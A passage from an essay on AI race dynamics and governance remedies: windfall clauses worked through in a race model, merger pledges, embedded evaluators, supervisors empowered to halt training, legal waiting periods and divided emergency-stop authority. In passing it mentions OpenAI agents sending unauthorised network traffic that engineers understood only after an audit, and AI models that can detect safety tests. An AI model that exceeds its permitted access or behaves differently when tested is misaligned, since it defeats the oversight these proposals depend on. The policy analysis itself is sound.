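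Critch expects it to be difficult or impossible to bring a case against the automated companies, because American antitrust law mainly restricts conduct that harms consumers and these companies supply so many cheap goods. Someone could still sue over a lorry crash, so liability may work well when a victim can trace the damage to one company's decision, but it works poorly when a whole industry loses skills and every company contributed a little to the loss. It would also hardly restrain an army that feared losing a war.

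## What could slow a race or settle who is in charge

Liability does little to stop rivals from pressuring each other to move faster, and it doesn't settle who commands a system that several parties claim. Other remedies are meant to address these problems by reducing the reward for winning, limiting the number of competitors, letting rivals check on each other, or deciding in advance who may order a stop.

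### Sharing the winnings

Developers race partly because winning is worth so much more than losing. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which each developer promises to donate a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe's group mainly wanted to spread the benefits, but Bova and colleagues added the clause to the Armstrong model and found that it could also make the race safer.

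Two numbers describe the clause. One is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, τ. The other is "donation enmity", *d*, which measures how much a developer dislikes the chosen causes. At 0 it values a donation as highly as keeping the money, and at 1 it thinks the donation as bad as a disaster. With the clause in force, developers act as though their enmity towards each other, *e*, had shrunk to

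*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by this smaller number, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas to Alder and Birch, with a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and a donation enmity of 0.4.

| Share pledged | Risk of disaster | Alder expects | Birch expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 25% | 64% | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
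| 80% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A modest pledge barely helps, because Birch still wants to win almost as much as before. Pledging about 80 per cent of the prize removes the danger, and both companies expect more than they would without the clause. Alder keeps a fifth of the prize instead of all of it, but it places some value on the donations and no longer faces a 70 per cent chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing.

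The clause is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. If *d* is below 1 / (1 + *s*), where *s* is Alder's safety level without the clause, Alder gains from a pledge strong enough to guarantee safety. Here the limit on *d* is 0.77. With a smaller lead, *s* is lower and the limit is higher, so Alder would accept causes it likes even less. A leader that is already fully safe gains nothing from the clause, but the clause is also unnecessary in that case.

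These results assume that everyone signs. In Bova and colleagues' version, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins. They find that companies that signed early would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead, because they would usually still be better off with the pledge than without it.

That finding covers the race itself. A company that has already won would be richer if it broke its promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues warned that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that companies stand to gain so much from a believable clause that they have a strong incentive to find a way to make it so, but this doesn't show that a way exists.

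The clause also does little about disputed ownership. A thief who copies the model has not signed it, and a government that seizes the model may not honour the company's pledge. Donations also would not reassure a state that fears domination by its rival. The clause therefore suits commercial competition between companies much better than a struggle for power between countries.

### Joining the leader

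OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Such a pledge helps most when the leader's closest rival keeps it, though that company also has the most to lose by doing so. In the Armstrong model with five teams, µ = 1, maximum enmity and public capabilities, the average risk of disaster is 83 per cent. If the second-placed team stands aside, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third, so its average lead doubles and the risk falls to 67 per cent. If the two weakest teams merge and still trail the second, the risk stays at 83 per cent.

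The Charter also left OpenAI to decide whether the other project was careful enough to deserve help. A company that wants to keep competing can easily find fault with its rival's safety work. Musk's lawsuit didn't establish whether a donor can hold OpenAI to its founding purpose, so it is unclear who could enforce this promise.

A joint international project would end the race among its members by combining their work. But the members would then be joint owners, and they would dispute control of the system instead. As with Critch and Russell's jointly owned system, members who lost the dispute might later want to leave with a copy, so the members would have to settle from the start who holds the weights and whose consent is needed to run them.

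### Letting outsiders see inside

Embedded evaluators are independent testers who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading company admit a team of them. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same, although Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls its version only "somewhat embedded".

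This remedy targets hidden progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators could avoid the danger of revealing who is ahead by telling other companies only whether a developer had broken its promises, not how far ahead it was.

Anthropic's delay shows why outsiders want such checks. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November training date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from its 14-day wait. The post does accept that the company delayed something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

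An evaluator with access to the company's calendars and computing records could establish the dates. Deciding whether an experiment is safety work is harder, because research on making a model follow instructions can also make it more capable.

### Who can say no?

An evaluator can discover a problem without being able to stop anything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away through one delegation after another until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want every developer, funder, regulator and user of advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

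- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer must name a person, give a date and include a number that somebody else can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done either. This standard is hard to meet. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that they could not find a laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

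One proposal would turn the evaluator into a supervisor. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor's team, so that no company could cut off the money after an unwelcome finding. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a restricted environment.

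Such a supervisor could stop a system but not use it, so it would not add to the pressure to hurry. In the invented case, it could have halted Alder's model in February while the board, the ministry and the staff argued. But it could not have decided which of them was entitled to command the model, because that would still take a law.

Banking supervision is the main precedent, but it has not always worked. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse. It expressed concerns for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company might likewise hesitate to order a stop that would wipe out billions of dollars in market value.

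**Time to check.** Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish how long a new model took to build and how long an independent review of it took. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months and a proper review takes six months. After two years, the company has built six generations and a single review team has reviewed four. If AI help cuts the building time to two months, the company builds twelve in the same period while the team still reviews four. Readers could compare the two times to see whether unreviewed work is piling up, though not whether a model is safe. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

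A company can publish all this on its own, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave binding requirements to stop to a later contract between developers, and eventually to law, because a company that bound itself first would fall behind. The contract would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed.

In the earlier example, where each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, requiring eight signatures instead of all ten cuts the chance of failure from 65 to about 7 per cent. But one or two developers may then be free to race against the rest, so the lower threshold works only if those developers are too far behind to catch up during a stop.

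The evidence for these measures is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and acknowledge that each one dealt with something slower than AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their case is strongest on settling who is in charge. They admit that publication would do little to slow a race unless customers and investors refused to deal with developers who failed to answer.

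### A speed limit in law

Amodei's November essay proposes going straight to legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training or use if the risk to society was unacceptable. The authorities would have to follow a clear procedure, unlike in June, when the order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market gave no details of the danger.

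The most original part is a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each generation must help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds of improvement a year, however fast AI research becomes, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

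The 90-day wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. It lengthens a six-month round of research by at most half, but if AI cuts the research to a week, the wait takes up almost the whole cycle. The rule's weak point is the phrase "much more capable". Ten successive gains of 7 per cent nearly double capability, but a company might argue that none of them was large enough to trigger the wait.

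Another of Amodei's principles would let the authorities block an AI model that passes a capability threshold before its safeguards have caught up. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that a government would enforce it. In their model, safety is a single number that everyone can see, but real regulators would have to judge it from tests that some AI models can detect.

Alaga and Schuett suggested in *Coordinated pausing* that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other developers should all pause some work. That way, the developer that finds the danger would not fall behind its competitors. But a company might test less thoroughly if a bad result would pause work across the industry.

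Some critics think any form of pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic profits from continuing, which is a good reason to give that judgement to someone else, even if a permanent ban goes too far.

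### What anyone actually promised in 2026

The year's public attempts to slow the race began with *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. GitHub user akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatures, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people as of 28 July, nearly a quarter of whom signed anonymously. The employees could not commit their companies to anything, but the number of signatures gave managers a reason to worry about losing staff.

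On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

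The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives November as the deadline for the next exchange.

Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in November OpenAI published figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using this measure to help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. A regulator could in principle limit how fast it falls. But base-model perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, so it would miss gains from later reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

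Mowshowitz also praises an OpenAI post that argues against handing the future over to AI. He adds that people in the wider debate still need a plan beyond saying that handover is not the plan.

| Step | Who made a promise | What they promised | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | No company | Nothing binding | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's plan, 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | To admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
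| US–China dialogue, September | Both governments | To talk and to set up an incident channel | Each other | None announced |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor, and an overseer Trump said he would name | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's measures, 30 November | Anthropic | A trial 14-day wait and training delayed to January | Mostly Anthropic | Bad publicity, and legal risk if it misled investors |
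| OpenAI's proposals, November | Nobody | Nothing binding | Nobody | None |

None of these promises would stop a company that was determined to continue, which is why Amodei wants binding law.

Binding laws in California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws help outsiders see a company's risks, but requiring publication is a much weaker control than being able to halt a training run.

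### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing a federal testing body to the DMV, the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. He expects that every model would have to wait in line while China wins.

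This objection has some force, because fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If supervision and testing cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, and one with $500 million would spend 20 per cent. Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would pay nothing. But a start-up that caught up would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.

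Amodei rejects two protections that an established company would normally want. Zvi quotes him as saying that obeying AI law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to set stricter rules than Congress. In June, Anthropic had still proposed that federal law displace state law on the specific safety functions it covered. Amodei's position makes regulatory capture a less convincing explanation for the proposal as a whole, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure.

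Most of the race models also suggest that a race would be safer with fewer competitors, so entrenchment might reduce haste while concentrating power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose shared supervisory services and lighter duties for less capable developers, and they insist that supervised companies must not write the rules.

Under competition law, an agreement between rivals to release products later can look like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. Consumers brought an antitrust suit in September 2026. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

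A statute that imposes the same wait on everyone would largely avoid the competition-law problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from competition law, but this is riskier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperating firms sometimes prefer to take turns running a risk they could avoid, so someone outside the industry would have to set the terms of the agreements.

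### Washington and China

The president is the most immediate obstacle to a law. Trump cites the risk that China will catch up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals also met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

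Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. That makes hearings and bills more likely, but Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. State laws may therefore arrive sooner than federal ones, unless Congress blocks them.

Amodei responds to the argument about China by proposing to protect the American lead and using part of that time to work on safety. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and take stronger measures against theft and distillation. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

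If safety advances at 0.4 of full speed, as in the earlier example, and the leader slows to match it, a six-month lead would last ten months and a twelve-month lead would last twenty. The four-month lead over open-weight models would last less than seven. Export controls can therefore provide a limited amount of time for caution, but a theft could end it at once. China may also see the controls as an attempt to dominate it, which would make cooperation on safety harder.

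An agreement with China could last longer if each side could check that the other was complying. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites under a 1987 agreement, despite deep distrust. Data centres would be harder to inspect than missile sites.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a United Nations process to work out how to verify compliance with AI agreements before the next major advance in capability. The process would draw on experience with arms control and give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. It would probably be slow, but it could begin before the United States and China trusted each other. Reporting incidents requires even less trust, because each country benefits from learning quickly that a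 dangerous event was an accident.

### When the authority becomes the prize

Anyone who wants control over AI has a reason to capture a body that can halt every AI system. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would have the power to halt it. The same objection applies on a larger scale to the Toda Peace Institute's proposal for an international body that could certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

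Dividing the power to halt AI systems would make it less attractive to seize. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. Suppose any one of five authorities could halt a system for two weeks, but three had to agree to extend the halt. If each independently misjudged a harmless system 10 per cent of the time, at least one would halt it 41 per cent of the time, but three or more would agree to extend the halt less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted to shut down a rival for good would have to win over three authorities, and even then could not use the rival's system.

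A joint project is harder to protect this way because someone must be able to command the system it builds. Requiring several governments to consent before the system runs would offer little protection unless they also divided custody of the model's weights.
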